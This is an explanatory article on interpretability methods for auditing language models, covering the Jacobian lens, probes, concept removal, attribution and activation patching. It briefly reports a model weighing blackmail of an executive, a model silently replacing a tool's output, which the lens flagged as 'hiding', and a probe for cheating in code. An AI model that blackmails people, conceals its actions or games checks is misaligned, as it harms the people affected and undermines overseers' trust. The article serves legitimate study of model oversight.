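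The highest scores were far more trustworthy, and Goldberg and colleagues call the tokens with these scores SuperActivators. Their detector looks only at the highest-scoring token in each text or image and reports the concept if that token's score passes a threshold. They compared it with detectors that used the average token, the last token or a summary token, and with simply asking the model. They scored each method by F1, which combines the share of reports that are correct with the share of true cases found. A perfect detector scores 1. With a Llama model that handles text and images, the SuperActivator detector scored 0.45 on emotions in text, against 0.35 for the best alternative, and 0.83 on photographs of everyday objects, against 0.69. Detection usually worked best when only the top 5 to 10 per cent of scores from tokens within the concept passed the threshold, because lower thresholds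 let in too many false readings.

Goldberg and colleagues attribute the pattern to attention. Some attention heads respond to a concept and add more of it to tokens that already have it. In a simplified model, such a head changes the score s of token i to

s_i + λ × (a weighted average of all the tokens' scores), with weights proportional to exp(γ s_i s_j)

For example, suppose one word in a passage of 100 scores 2, another scores 1 and the rest score 0, and let λ and γ both be 1. After one step, the scores are about 2.73, 1.16 and 0.03. The gap between the top two words has grown by 57 per cent, and the gap between the second word and the rest by 13 per cent. Repeating this over several layers leaves a few words with much higher scores than the others.

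So a weak reading at one word is little evidence of whether the passage involves the concept, and averaging over all the words can hide the few informative readings. The exception was sparse autoencoder features, whose results were similar whatever fraction of scores passed the threshold, probably because training had already set most weak readings to zero.

The study tested whether readings agree with human labels of what a text or image contains. An unstated concept like the spider has no words of its own for people to label. Setting the threshold also requires labelled examples, which an auditor won't have for a concept nobody has thought of yet.

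### The Jacobian lens

The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, uses words from the model's vocabulary as candidate concepts, so each already has a name. It scores a word by how strongly an activation tends to make the model output that word, either immediately or later in the text.

Let h be the activation at layer ℓ and position t, and let y be the vector that the final layer produces at position t′, which is either t or a later position. If we add a small vector δ to h, then y changes by approximately Jδ. Here J is the Jacobian, a table of derivatives: the entry in row i and column j is the rate at which the i-th number in y changes with the j-th number in h. Multiplying Jδ by W_U, the matrix that turns final vectors into token scores, gives the approximate change in every token's score, apart from a rescaling step. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* averages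 these tables over positions and prompts and applies the result to the whole activation:

J_ℓ = the average of ∂y/∂h over t, t′ and prompts

scores = W_U · norm(J_ℓ h)

The norm function is the model's own rescaling step. Each row of W_U J_ℓ is the J-lens vector for one token. Apart from the rescaling, a token's score is the inner product of its J-lens vector with h.

A Jacobian from a single prompt would mix up what an activation represents with how the model uses it in that prompt. Suppose that on the spider prompt, strengthening the spider direction raises the score of "8" by 4 and the score of "spider" by 1. A lens built from this prompt alone would translate the spider direction as "8". But few other contexts connect spiders with the number 8, while a stronger spider direction makes the word "spider" more likely to appear later in many contexts. If the first effect occurs in 1% of contexts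 and the second in 50%, the average increases across all contexts are 0.04 for "8" and 0.5 for "spider".

The researchers averaged over 1,000 passages of 128 tokens each. Ten passages were enough to beat the two older lenses, and the rest brought only modest gains. Because the lens relies on an average, it can't reproduce what the later layers do on a particular prompt. Another limitation is that it applies derivatives, which describe small changes, to an entire activation.

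The older logit lens skips the remaining layers and multiplies h by W_U directly. This is equivalent to replacing J_ℓ with the identity matrix, which is reasonable near the end of the model but poor in earlier layers, where directions can have different meanings than in the final layer. *J-Space* (2026), an article on the Hugging Face website, compares the two lenses on Gemma 3 4B, an open model with 34 layers, using the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". In the logit lens, "spider" and "legs" appeared only after layer 26, and "eight" at layer 29. In the J-lens, "spiders" appeared at layer 21 and ranked first from layer 22 to layer 24, after which "legs" and "claws" replaced it at the top.

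The tuned lens also uses a separate matrix for each layer, but researchers train it to predict the model's final output. This makes it better at finding the answer but worse at finding the intermediate steps. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* includes a prompt whose answer is "red" and whose unstated intermediate step is "Mars". In successive layers, the J-lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red". The tuned lens showed "red" from a little over a third of the way through the model.

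The researchers also assembled six sets of prompts that involve known but unstated steps, and the J-lens found those steps more reliably than either alternative on all six. Its lead over the logit lens was modest on two-hop prompts and larger on several other kinds, such as rhyming couplets and arithmetic. The J-lens was the worst of the three at predicting the model's next token. That is not a disadvantage for finding intermediate concepts, because a lens that always predicted the next token would show only the answer.

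### Two lists from one activation

The simplest way to get a list from the J-lens is to take the highest-scoring words, but near-synonyms can fill the list and leave out other concepts. Suppose an activation is h = (1, 0.5) and the lens has three vectors, a = (1, 0) for "spider", b = (0.98, 0.2) for "spiders" and c = (0, 1) for "legs". Their scores, which are their inner products with h, are 1, 1.08 and 0.5, so a list of the top two words contains "spiders" and "spider" but not "legs".

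The alternative is sparse decomposition, which looks for a few vectors that add up to the activation h. A greedy version starts with b, which has the highest score, and subtracts from h the multiple of b closest to it. This leaves about (−0.06, 0.28). The remainder's inner product is −0.06 with a and 0.28 with c, so the second choice is c. Together, b and c give h exactly, as 1.02b + 0.30c, and the list is now "spiders" and "legs". The vectors in the first list, a and b, can't do this, because their closest sum with non-negative weights is still 0.29 away from h.

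The second list isn't unique, because a + 0.5c also equals h exactly, which would give "spider" and "legs". A real J-lens has more vectors than the activation has dimensions, so there are many ways to rebuild an activation from them. A decomposition may leave out a word only because it includes a near-synonym instead, much as a specific feature in a sparse autoencoder can keep a general one from activating.

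The J-space is the set of activations that can be built in this way from a small number of J-lens vectors, usually no more than 25. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* gets this figure by adding vectors one at a time until the next one improves the reconstruction less than a random direction would. In the middle layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the median was about 25 vectors, so some activations need more. In the first third of the layers, the number was close to zero.

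Twenty-five vectors can represent fewer than 25 separate ideas. After the model read the single word "shark", its J-lens list included "whale", "fish", "submarine" and "ocean". When it read a list of unrelated words, only about six of them appeared in the lens at once across all the middle layers, and only one or two at a single layer.

These vectors also account for little of the activation's variance. In the layers the researchers measured, they explained at most 10 percentage points more of it than the same number of random directions. Even so, a component with a tenth of a vector's squared length is nearly a third as long as the vector. Variance also doesn't measure how much a component influences the output. For example, the swap that changed the spider answer from 8 to 6 altered only the part of the activation along two J-lens vectors.

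Much of what the J-lens misses appears to be grammar and bookkeeping. The researchers checked which sparse autoencoder features point along a few J-lens vectors. Excluding features that simply promote the next word, the share that did peaked at about 15 per cent of the dictionary. The other features included one for the first digit of a page range in a citation and one for the variable in a loop that counts down. An account of how the model formats a bibliography would need such features, which the J-lens would leave out.

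Its most serious limitation is that it can name only concepts that are single tokens in the model's vocabulary. When Claude read a scenario in which it could blackmail an executive, the lens showed only the fragment "black", and a reader had to guess the rest. "Photosynthesis" appeared as "phot". The researchers built an extension, the template lens, from activations recorded just before the model would say each of about 12,700 words. It handled long words about as well as short ones, but it sometimes showed the answer too early, as the tuned lens does. Trained decoders can describe activations in whole phrases, but they require more resources.

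The auditor in the supplier case might therefore see "misleading" and "buyer" without learning whether the two belong together. A single suggestive word can also be misread. In one test, Claude silently replaced a tool's wrong output with the right value. The lens had shown "hiding" before the wrong output arrived, and the researchers attribute the word to instructions that described tool calls as private. They also report that the top words at some positions made no sense to them.

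### From firing features to contributing ones

A feature list shows what fires and a J-lens list shows what the model is disposed to say, but neither shows what affects the answer on this prompt. Attribution estimates that effect. Let F again be the output under study, and let g be its gradient, the list of rates at which F changes with each number in h. Raising feature i by 1 adds its direction d_i to the activation, so F changes at the rate g · d_i. The feature's estimated contribution is its value times this rate:

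contribution of feature i ≈ f_i × (g · d_i)

A single backward pass gives g, and with it the contribution of every feature at that layer and position. Ablation would take a separate run for each feature.

In the earlier example with an animal number and a language number, the activation is (1, 1), and g for the lead of "8" over "6" is (3, 0). The animal therefore contributes 3 to the lead and the language contributes 0, so erasing the animal lowers the lead by 3 and erasing the language leaves it unchanged. To estimate the effect of swapping one value for another, we multiply the rate by the difference between the two values.

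The estimates were exact here because the example is linear, but real models are nonlinear. Suppose the later layers respond to the spider feature only up to a value of 0.5, and its value on this prompt is 1. A small change then has no effect, so the gradient and the estimated contribution are both zero, even though setting the feature to zero would remove its whole effect on the answer. A low attribution score is therefore a weak reason to drop a candidate, and a high score still needs to be checked with an actual intervention.

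Attribution alone doesn't make the list short, either. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* compared each input with a corrupted version and scored the features whose values differed between the two. About 10,700 to 31,100 features per example had nonzero scores, so the researcher still has to choose a cut-off. Feature splitting can cause that cut-off to miss a concept. A single spider feature that contributes 1.2 would pass a cut-off of 0.2, but if the dictionary had split it into twelve features that fire together and contribute 0.1 each, none of them would pass.

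Anthropic's attribution graphs, introduced in 2025, apply the same idea to the links between features. Each node is a feature that fires on the prompt, and each arrow shows how much one feature contributes to another or to the output. As *J-Space* recounts, Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* traced multi-step reasoning and rhyme planning in Claude 3.5 Haiku. If a model solves the spider riddle in two steps, we would expect arrows from "webs" and "animal" to "spider", and from "spider" to "8". If it had memorised the sentence instead, we would expect the main arrows to run directly from the wording to "8", even if a spider feature fired.

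The arrows depend on treating the model as linear near this prompt. Attention is linear only if we hold fixed how much each position draws from the others. The resulting graph can show what attention carried from "webs" to the last word, but not why attention drew on "webs".

The calculation includes an error term for whatever the dictionary fails to reconstruct. Suppose the lead of "8" over "6" is 3, and attribution assigns 1.2 to a spider feature, 0.6 to a feature for webs and 1.2 to the error. These add up to the full lead, but two fifths of it isn't attributed to any identified concept. The error might contain more of the spider representation, which the dictionary captured only in part, or it might contain a memorized quiz question. These possibilities imply conflicting explanations of how the model solved the riddle, but the graph would look the same for both.

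Ablating the spider feature wouldn't conclusively show whether the model uses the spider concept. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, for example, ablating a feature means setting its value to zero and leaving the error term unchanged. Any part of the spider representation in the error term would remain, and later layers could still use it.

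## Probes and the removal of a concept

An auditor who suspects that a model uses a particular concept can train a probe to read it from the activations, remove the direction the probe relies on, and see whether the model's answer changes. This edit acts on the whole activation, so it also affects the part that a sparse autoencoder fails to reconstruct. But a probe can succeed for reasons that have little to do with the model, and it is hard to remove one concept without damaging others.

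### Training a probe

To train a probe for the animal in question, a researcher runs the model on many descriptions of animals, records the activation at one layer and token position for each, and labels it with the right animal. The model's own weights stay fixed. For a concept with two values, such as spider and ant, the usual linear probe is

p(spider | h) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h + b)))

Training adjusts the direction w and the constant b until the probe gives high probabilities to the correct labels. The researcher then measures the probe's accuracy on new descriptions and compares it with the accuracy of always guessing the most common value.

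High accuracy shows that a linear rule can extract information about the animal from the activations, but it doesn't identify a unique direction. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) trained a probe for true and false answers with four strengths of the penalty on large weights. All four versions were at least 98 per cent accurate on their training data. Yet only about four of the 30 dictionary features that mattered most under the strongest penalty were also among the 30 that mattered most under no penalty.

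### Ruling out other explanations

A probe with enough parameters can memorise its training examples. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (Truong, 2026) describes a control for this that Hewitt and Liang devised in 2019. They gave each word a random label, the same one wherever the word occurred, and trained the probe on those labels. The labels have no pattern, so a probe can learn them only by memorising each word's label. Accuracy on the real labels therefore means little unless it is well above accuracy on the random ones.

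A probe's accuracy on real labels can be close to its accuracy on random ones even when the two tasks differ greatly in difficulty. In one case that Truong cites, a probe scored 97.5 per cent on the real labels and 91.9 per cent on the random ones. Voita and Titov, who reported it in 2020, also measured how many bits it takes to send the labels to someone who already has the activations, which is fewer when the labels follow an easily learned pattern. The real labels took 85 kilobits and the random ones 470. *Pareto Probing* (2020) recommends judging a probe on accuracy and complexity together, because it is easy to do well on either one alone.

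Another control is to run the same probe on an untrained copy of the network. Random weights preserve some of the information in a text, so a probe can often recover something about the words from the untrained network's activations. Only accuracy above what the probe reaches on the untrained copy can come from what the model learned.

A probe can also learn to rely on the phrasing of its training examples rather than the concept. In *Causal Tongue-Tie*, Ding and Zhang (2026) trained probes to read the answers to yes-or-no questions about cause and effect, written in five phrasings. Probes were at least 95 per cent accurate on the phrasing they had learned from, but averaged only 67 per cent on the others, where guessing gives about 50. An auditor's probe for "misleading the buyer" might likewise detect the style of the sales letters in its training set instead.

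A program given only the text may do as well as the probe. For the spider prompt, it could map "webs" to "spider" without a language model. Sion (2026) included such a baseline in *Before the Choice*, a study of whether Gemma-4-31B, a Google model, represents the path it doesn't take through a small network of states. The first version used a probe to predict the last state on that path. Sion then noticed that this state always had the smallest reward in the prompt, so a program could find it without following any path.

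Sion switched to a state in the middle of the path and tested the probe on 293 matched pairs of problems. The probe got both members right in 2.0 per cent of pairs, while a program that used seven features of the text and the model's choice did so in 19.5 per cent. The probe's method couldn't reliably recover even some labels that appeared in the prompt, so the result doesn't show that the model ignored the other path.

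### Readable but unnecessary

A probe can pass these controls and still detect a property that the model doesn't need. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy, 2020) showed this with training sets in which a property could not help with the task. The researchers trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In one training set every sentence was in the past tense, so tense could not help a network choose an answer. The researchers then trained a probe to tell past from present in the networks' representations of other sentences.

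For one network design, the probe was 82.8 per cent accurate, compared with 82.9 per cent when the same design was trained on an equally large set with mixed tenses. Guessing would have been 50 per cent accurate. Probes for whether the subject or the object was singular gave similar results.

Much of this information came from the pretrained word vectors the networks started with. In the same design, the probe's accuracy on tense fell from 82.5 to 61.4 per cent when the networks started with random word vectors instead. This comparison resembles the untrained control, except that these networks were still trained on the task. In artificial tasks, networks even encoded properties that the researchers had added to the data at random.

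Those networks were small and predate today's language models. Researchers have since found the same separation in models that generate text, where a probe can recover a correct answer that the model fails to give. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models*, Karim, Sheaib and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model. One prompt, for example, set one key to "apple" and another to "banana", then asked for the first key's value. The researchers separated the parts of the prompt with stretches of 256 filler tokens in which the wrong value kept reappearing. The model gave the right value only 20 per cent of the time.

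Karim and colleagues trained a linear probe to predict the right value from the final layer's activations, then tested it on new trials in which the model had named a wrong value. The probe's accuracy was 0.739, compared with about 0.02 expected from guessing among some 50 values. A probe on the middle layer scored 0.083, and one on the input vectors 0.019, so the value became readable at the last position only late in the computation. The final-layer probe's accuracy fell to 0.390 with 512 filler tokens, and to between 0.124 and 0.354 when a single key changed value several times and the question asked for its first value.

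Describing the value as "present but not used" claims more than the probe can show. The right value may have raised its own score in the output, even though the wrong value still scored higher. To find out, we would have to change the value inside the model and see whether its score changed.

Ding and Zhang found a similar gap in eight models with up to 72 billion parameters. Their prompts described worlds that contradict common sense, such as one in which smoking prevents lung cancer. Probes recovered the answer that followed from the prompt at least 96.9 per cent of the time, while the models gave it only 35 to 52.5 per cent of the time. Shuffling the labels reduced the probes' accuracy by 30 to 36 points, which makes memorisation an unlikely explanation. A more serious concern is that the probes did poorly on new phrasings, which suggests that they partly detect the question's wording.

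### Removing a direction

The simplest way to remove a concept is to subtract the part of the activation that lies along the probe's direction:

h′ = h − ((w · h) / (w · w)) w

This operation is a projection. Suppose the activation is h = (3, 4) and the concept's direction is w = (1, 0). Then w · h = 3, and removing the concept leaves h′ = (0, 4). Now w · h′ = 0, as it would be for any original activation.

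Now suppose the model reads a second concept along (0.6, 0.8). The edit lowers this reading from 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5.0 to 0.8 × 4 = 3.2. Because the two directions overlap, removing the first concept also removes 36 per cent of the second one's reading. If the model's answer changes, we can't tell which of the two concepts it depended on.

A single removal may also leave information about the concept in the activation. If a third number in the activation were a copy of the first, a probe that used only the first number would be perfectly accurate, but removing its direction would leave the copy unchanged. Iterative nullspace projection (INLP), a method from 2020, trains a linear probe, removes the directions the probe uses, and trains a new probe on what remains, repeating this until a new probe does hardly better than guessing the most common value.

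LEACE (2023) replaces the loop with a single calculation. It shifts the activations so that their average is the same for every value of the concept, so a linear probe can learn only how common each value is. It makes the smallest linear edit that achieves this. *A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing* (Guerner, Liu and colleagues, 2023) found that LEACE needed only one direction for grammatical number in English verbs. That direction held a large share of the information about number, and removing it left most other information in place.

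Both methods protect only against linear probes. For example, the activations for spiders and ants could have the same average, with those for spiders far from it and those for ants close to it. A nonlinear probe could then still separate the two groups.

Removing all information about a concept may also be the wrong goal when concepts are correlated. Guerner and colleagues imagine a language in which "walk" occurs only in the plural and "go" only in the singular. The verb then determines the number, so removing all information about number would mean removing the verb as well. To avoid this, they evaluate a removal on artificial activations that combine the number part of one activation with the rest of another, which breaks the correlation. By their standard, the number part should contain all the information about number and nothing else.

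### Amnesic probing

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, used INLP to test which grammatical properties a model relies on to predict words. They studied BERT, a 2018 Google model that predicts a word from the text on both sides of it. They removed one property at a time from its final activations and measured how often it still predicted the right word. For comparison, they removed as many random directions as INLP had removed. Before any removal, BERT was right 94 per cent of the time in a setting where it could see the word it had to predict.

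| Property | Directions removed | Probe accuracy before removal (%) | Words right after removal (%) | Words right after random removal (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 738 | 76.0 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, fine | 585 | 89.5 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech, coarse | 264 | 92.3 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Type of name | 133 | 93.5 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85.1 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
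| End of a phrase | 22 | 83.1 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

Removing parts of speech damaged the model's predictions far more than removing random directions did. Probes could easily read phrase boundaries, for which guessing is right about 59 per cent of the time, but removing them slightly improved the predictions. Across the six properties, the rank correlation between probe accuracy and importance to the predictions was only about 0.09.

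The researchers also checked whether INLP had removed too much. They gave BERT the true value of the removed property and retrained the last step of the prediction. Accuracy returned to about its original level for every property except grammatical relation, where it reached only 74 per cent.

The result for grammatical relation is weak because removing 738 directions from BERT's 768-number activations leaves little information of any kind, and the random control did nearly as much damage. The result for phrase boundaries depends on whether the word is hidden. When the researchers hid the word, as in BERT's training, removing the boundaries reduced accuracy by 0.8 and 1.5 points, while random removals reduced it by less than half a point. Elazar and colleagues also suggest that BERT may use phrase boundaries in earlier layers, which a removal at the last layer can't test.

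### Completeness and selectivity

Later researchers kept this design but questioned how well the removal works. In *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024) judge an edit by whether it is complete, meaning it fully removes or changes the target concept, and selective, meaning it leaves other concepts alone. In the example above, projecting out (1, 0) is complete for a reading along that direction, but it isn't fully selective, because it lowers the second concept's reading from 5.0 to 3.2. Leaving the activation unchanged would be fully selective but not at all complete.

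To score an edit, Canby and colleagues train separate validation probes on examples that they don't use to design the edit. After a removal, the validation probe for the target should find every value equally likely. If the concept has two values and the probe gives one of them probability p, then

completeness = 1 − 2 |p − ½|

For another two-valued concept, let q be the probability that its probe gives to one value before the edit, and q′ the probability afterwards:

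selectivity = 1 − |q′ − q| / max(q, 1 − q)

For example, a shift from 0.9 to 0.7 gives a selectivity of 0.78. Reliability is the harmonic mean of the two scores, so it is low if either score is low.

They tested BERT on sentences such as "the boy with the keys locks the door", with the verb hidden. The target concept was whether the subject, "boy", is singular or plural, and the other concept was whether the noun nearer the verb, "keys", is singular or plural. The table gives each method's scores in the final layer at its most reliable setting. RLACE is another linear removal method. AlterRep uses linear probes to change the concept to its other value, and FGSM does the same with a nonlinear probe.

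| Method | Edit | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INLP | removes the value | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| RLACE | removes the value | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |
| AlterRep | changes the value | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM | changes the value | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |

A completeness of 0.33 means that, after INLP, the validation probe still assigned one value a probability of about 83 per cent on average. AlterRep uses the same classifiers as INLP, but it moves the activation to the other side of the boundary between singular and plural instead of removing the difference.

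Canby and colleagues suggest that removal fails because its result corresponds to no possible input. "Boy" can become "boys", but every English noun has a grammatical number. The validation probe was trained only on natural activations, so its confident prediction on an edited one may be an error rather than evidence that the information survived. That would explain INLP's poor score, but it would not make the method safe to use, because the model's later layers were also trained only on natural activations and may make similar errors.

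No method was reliable in every layer. The nonlinear edits did best in layers 1 to 9, and AlterRep did best in the last three. The study didn't test LEACE, a newer method. *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) applies the same scores to two more recent models, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Pythia-70M, but its main comparison includes no removal methods.

### When nothing changes, and when something does

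Suppose a researcher removes "spider" from the activation at the last word of the spider prompt, and the model still answers 8. The concept may still be present in a direction the probe missed. It may also remain at the word "webs", and attention in the next layer can copy it back to the last word. Or the model may already have retrieved the number of legs, so its answer no longer depends on the concept.

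Later components can also compensate when a concept is removed, as Hu and colleagues noted for attention heads. Suppose one component uses the spider concept to add 3 to the lead of "8" over "6". A later component, which stores the sentence from a quiz, adds nothing when the lead is high and 2 when it is low. Removing the spider concept takes away 3, but the later component adds 2, so the measured effect is only 1. Holding the later component at its original output would recover the full effect. Without that step, a small effect is weak evidence that the model doesn't use the concept. Two concepts can mask each other's effects in the same way if each compensates for the other's removal.

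A large effect can also mislead. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) points out that more powerful edits may remove a concept more completely but also cause more unintended changes, which makes it hard to attribute a change in behaviour to the concept. An edited activation may also be unlike any that the model normally computes. For example, if later layers received only +1 for a spider and −1 for an ant during training, then training did not determine how they respond to 0.

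Removing a random direction for comparison is only a partial safeguard. Ding and Zhang compared Qwen2.5-7B's predictions on 30 pairs of questions, with cause and effect reversed within each pair. Removing a single direction at layer 27 reduced the difference between the paired predictions by 96 per cent, while removing a random one changed it by less than 1 per cent. On that comparison alone, the direction appears to carry the answer.

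But LEACE, which removes all the information about the label that a linear probe can use, reduced the difference by only 22 per cent. This suggests that much of the 96 per cent came from something else that differed within the pairs. Ding and Zhang acknowledge that their original label for the answer is partly mixed up with the format of the question. The direction clearly affects the predictions, but it may represent more than the answer.

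### What a probe reads and what drives the answer

Tiwari and colleagues used sparse autoencoder features to compare what a probe reads with what affects a model's answer. They gave Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, an open Google model, factual statements about subjects such as cities and chemical elements, and told it to respond incorrectly. The model answered "True" or "False". Their probe was a direction at layer 20 that other researchers had designed to separate true statements from false ones. A random true statement scored higher along this direction than a random false one 98 per cent of the time.

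They then ranked the 16,384 features of an autoencoder in two ways. The first ranking used the size of w · d, where w is the probe's direction and d is the feature's, to measure how closely the two align. The second used the average size of the gradient of the lead of "True" over "False", which estimates how sensitive the answer is to each feature. The top 100 features in each ranking had only 12 in common, though fewer than one would be expected by chance.

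To test the difference, they ablated three equal-sized sets of features by subtracting each feature's contribution from the activation. Ablating 16 features near the top of both rankings flipped the answer on 13 per cent of statements, compared with 6 per cent for features near the top of the probe's ranking alone and 1 per cent for random features. Ablating 54 features from both rankings flipped 27 per cent. The model always answered with a valid "True" or "False", so the flips were not a sign of general breakdown.

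The features found only in the probe's ranking shifted the probe's reading by 24 per cent, compared with 5 per cent for the features found in both rankings, but they changed the model's answers less. This difference in answers was smaller when the researchers ranked features on half the statements and tested them on the other half. In that test, the features from the probe's ranking alone flipped 8.5 per cent of answers, and those from both rankings flipped 12.2 per cent.

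The researchers also selected 16 features by how much they contributed to the probe's reading on these statements, which depends on each feature's value as well as its direction. Ablating them flipped 17.6 per cent of answers, more than any other set of that size. Ablating the 16 features best aligned with the probe flipped 6.1 per cent, and ablating the 16 with the largest gradients flipped 5.4 per cent. A feature can align closely with the probe's direction and still contribute nothing to its reading because it hardly ever fires.

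Removing the probe's whole direction flipped 18.1 per cent of answers. The probe therefore detected something that affects the answer, but its weights alone are not enough to identify the features responsible. Tiwari and colleagues draw the same conclusion, which is narrower than their title suggests.

The ablation removed support for the answer "True", whether or not that answer was correct, so the flips also do not show that the model became more honest. In a test on 800 statements, 86 answers changed from "True" to "False" and only 4 the other way, and accuracy fell from 40 to 33 per cent.

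Ablating a large set of features can have a small effect even when some of those features strongly affect the answer. The share of flips peaked at 31 per cent with 96 features from both rankings ablated, then fell to 10 per cent with 126, because the last features pushed the answer in the opposite direction.

The evidence comes mainly from one model, one layer and one task. In a test on a probe for cheating in computer code, the autoencoder preserved only 26 per cent of the probe's signal. Ablating the features that best matched the probe then barely changed the probe's reading of the original activation. Before breaking a probe down into features, an auditor should check that the autoencoder's dictionary captures the signal the probe reads.

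### Predicting activations from concepts

We also can't use probe accuracies to judge which of two concepts matters more to a representation. In *Beyond Decodability*, Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026) found that a probe on wav2vec2, a speech model, identified the speaker with 94.5 per cent accuracy and the speech sound with 70.3 per cent. These figures aren't directly comparable, because the tasks differ in difficulty and in the number of possible answers.

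Shen and colleagues propose an encoding probe, which works in the opposite direction. It predicts the activation h from a list y of known properties of the input, such as the speaker, the sound and the word:

ĥ = B y + c

Training fits the matrix B and the constant vector c. The error is the unexplained variance, the share of the variation in h that ĥ does not capture. The researchers then leave out one group of properties, retrain the probe, and measure how much the error rises. The increase shows how much the omitted group adds to the remaining properties.

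In the basic speech model, leaving out the speaker's identity raised the encoding probe's error less than leaving out either the sound categories or the acoustic measurements, although the speaker was easy to decode. But in the top layers of a version trained to recognise speakers, the encoding probe explained almost none of the variation without the speaker's identity. Leaving out the sound categories made hardly any difference in those layers, even though an ordinary probe could still decode the sounds better than chance.

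The method also helps separate correlated concepts. A probe for grammar might succeed only because it recognises particular words, since many words are nearly always the same part of speech. In BERT, leaving out the grammar raised the error, though less than leaving out the words did. The activations therefore contained grammatical information that the word vectors in the list didn't supply.

These comparisons depend on how the researcher describes each concept, since a longer or richer description can explain more of the variation. They also measure how much of the activation varies with a concept, not how much the answer depends on it. Shen and colleagues say their method can't establish a causal role. Suppose the animal accounts for 1 per cent of the variation in a model's activations and the language of the prompt for 20 per cent. The encoding probe would rank the language far higher,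 even if later layers used only the animal to choose between 8 and 6.

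## Replacing one concept with another

If a researcher removes "spider" from an activation and the answer gets worse, the cause may be general damage. Replacing "spider" with "ant" is a stricter test, because the researcher can predict a specific new answer, 6 legs. It also keeps an animal concept in the activation, which removal does not.

The researcher needs to know more in advance, though, because she must choose a replacement concept and work out what the model should then say. For the spider prompt, she only needs to know how many legs an ant has. In the supplier case, the auditor would have to decide what should replace "misleading the buyer" and how the recommendation should then read.

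### Interchange interventions

A replacement can come from another prompt. In an interchange intervention, also called activation patching, a researcher runs the model on two inputs, the source and the base. She copies part of an activation from the source run into the base run, then lets the base run continue.

Suppose the base is the spider prompt and the source is "The animal that builds anthills is a kind of". If the copied part represents the animal, the base run should now end in 6. The source is about a different question because, if it were also about legs, the copied part might simply contain the answer 6.

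Causal abstraction is a theory of what such experiments can establish. It treats both the network and a hypothetical algorithm as sets of variables that determine one another, and provides a way to test whether they respond to interventions in the same way. Geiger (2024), in *State of Interpretability & Ideas for Scaling Up*, explains it with an algorithm that adds three numbers by first adding the first two. For 1, 2 and 3, the intermediate sum is 3 and the output is 6. For 4, 5 and 6, the intermediate sum is 9. Replacing the intermediate sum in the first calculation with 9 gives 9 + 3 = 12. If some part of a network stores the intermediate sum, copying its value from the second run into the first should also give 12.

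Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, state the condition formally. Let τ translate the network's states into the algorithm's. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if, for every input x and every intervention i on the network,

τ(network's result on x under i) = algorithm's result on τ(x) under τ(i)

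An algorithm matches a network exactly if intervening on the network and then translating the result into the algorithm's terms gives the same answer as translating first and then intervening on the algorithm. Real networks seldom meet this standard, so researchers report interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps after which the network gives the output that the algorithm predicts. *Causal Abstraction* (2023), which sets out the general theory, uses this score to measure how closely an algorithm approximates a network.

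*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) shows that many algorithms can match the same network, so a perfect score doesn't identify a single algorithm. On the spider prompt, the model might look up how many legs a spider has or how many an arachnid has, and swapping in an ant should give 6 either way. To tell these algorithms apart, we would need a question with different answers for spiders and scorpions.

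### Distributed alignment search

To copy the animal and nothing else, we need to know which part of the activation represents it. It probably won't be a particular set of numbers in the vector. Geiger and colleagues illustrate the problem with a tiny network that takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and should output "true" only if both are 1. It computes

h₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂

h₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂

and outputs "true" if h₁ + h₂ − 1.8 is above zero. It gets all four possible inputs right.

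Let the base be (0, 1) and the source (1, 1). Replacing the base's first input with the source's should change the output from false to true. The activations are (−0.34, 0.94) for the base and (0.60, 1.28) for the source. Copying h₁ from the source into the base gives (0.60, 0.94) and a total of −0.26. The output is still false, so h₁ doesn't represent the first input by itself.

But this activation is the pair of inputs rotated by 20 degrees. If we undo the rotation, copy the first coordinate and rotate back, we get (0.60, 1.28). The total is now 0.08, and the output is true. The network did represent the first input separately, but along a direction that involved both numbers.

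Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns such a rotation from examples:

1. The researcher writes down an algorithm with an intermediate variable, such as the animal, and chooses a layer, a token position and a number of dimensions k.
2. She runs the network on a base and a source, and multiplies both activations by a rotation matrix R.
3. She copies k coordinates from the rotated source to the rotated base, rotates the result back and continues the base run.
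4. She compares the output with the algorithm's prediction and adjusts R to reduce the error, leaving the network's own weights fixed.

If the network represents the variable in k dimensions at this activation, R should separate it from everything else in the activation after many repetitions. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) introduces Boundless DAS, a version that also learns k.

Geiger and colleagues tried DAS on a small network that compares two pairs of objects and should output "true" if both pairs match or neither does. The natural algorithm first decides whether each pair matches. DAS found a rotation of the first layer in which swaps always produced the output this algorithm predicted. With the best alignment that used whole neurons, they did so 73 per cent of the time. The predictions of an algorithm that stored only the identity of the first object were no better than chance.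 By the third layer, even the natural algorithm's predictions were barely better than chance with DAS, which is another reason a claim that a network uses a concept must specify a layer.

Their other experiment shows that a successful swap can be misleading about what a layer represents. They trained BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another when the two differ in a single word, such as "taxi" and "car". DAS found part of layer 9 that seemed to represent whether the first word implies the second, and swapping it gave the predicted answer every time. But the researchers could then split this part into a piece for each word, with accuracies of 97 to 98 per cent, so the layer had stored the two words rather than the relation between them.

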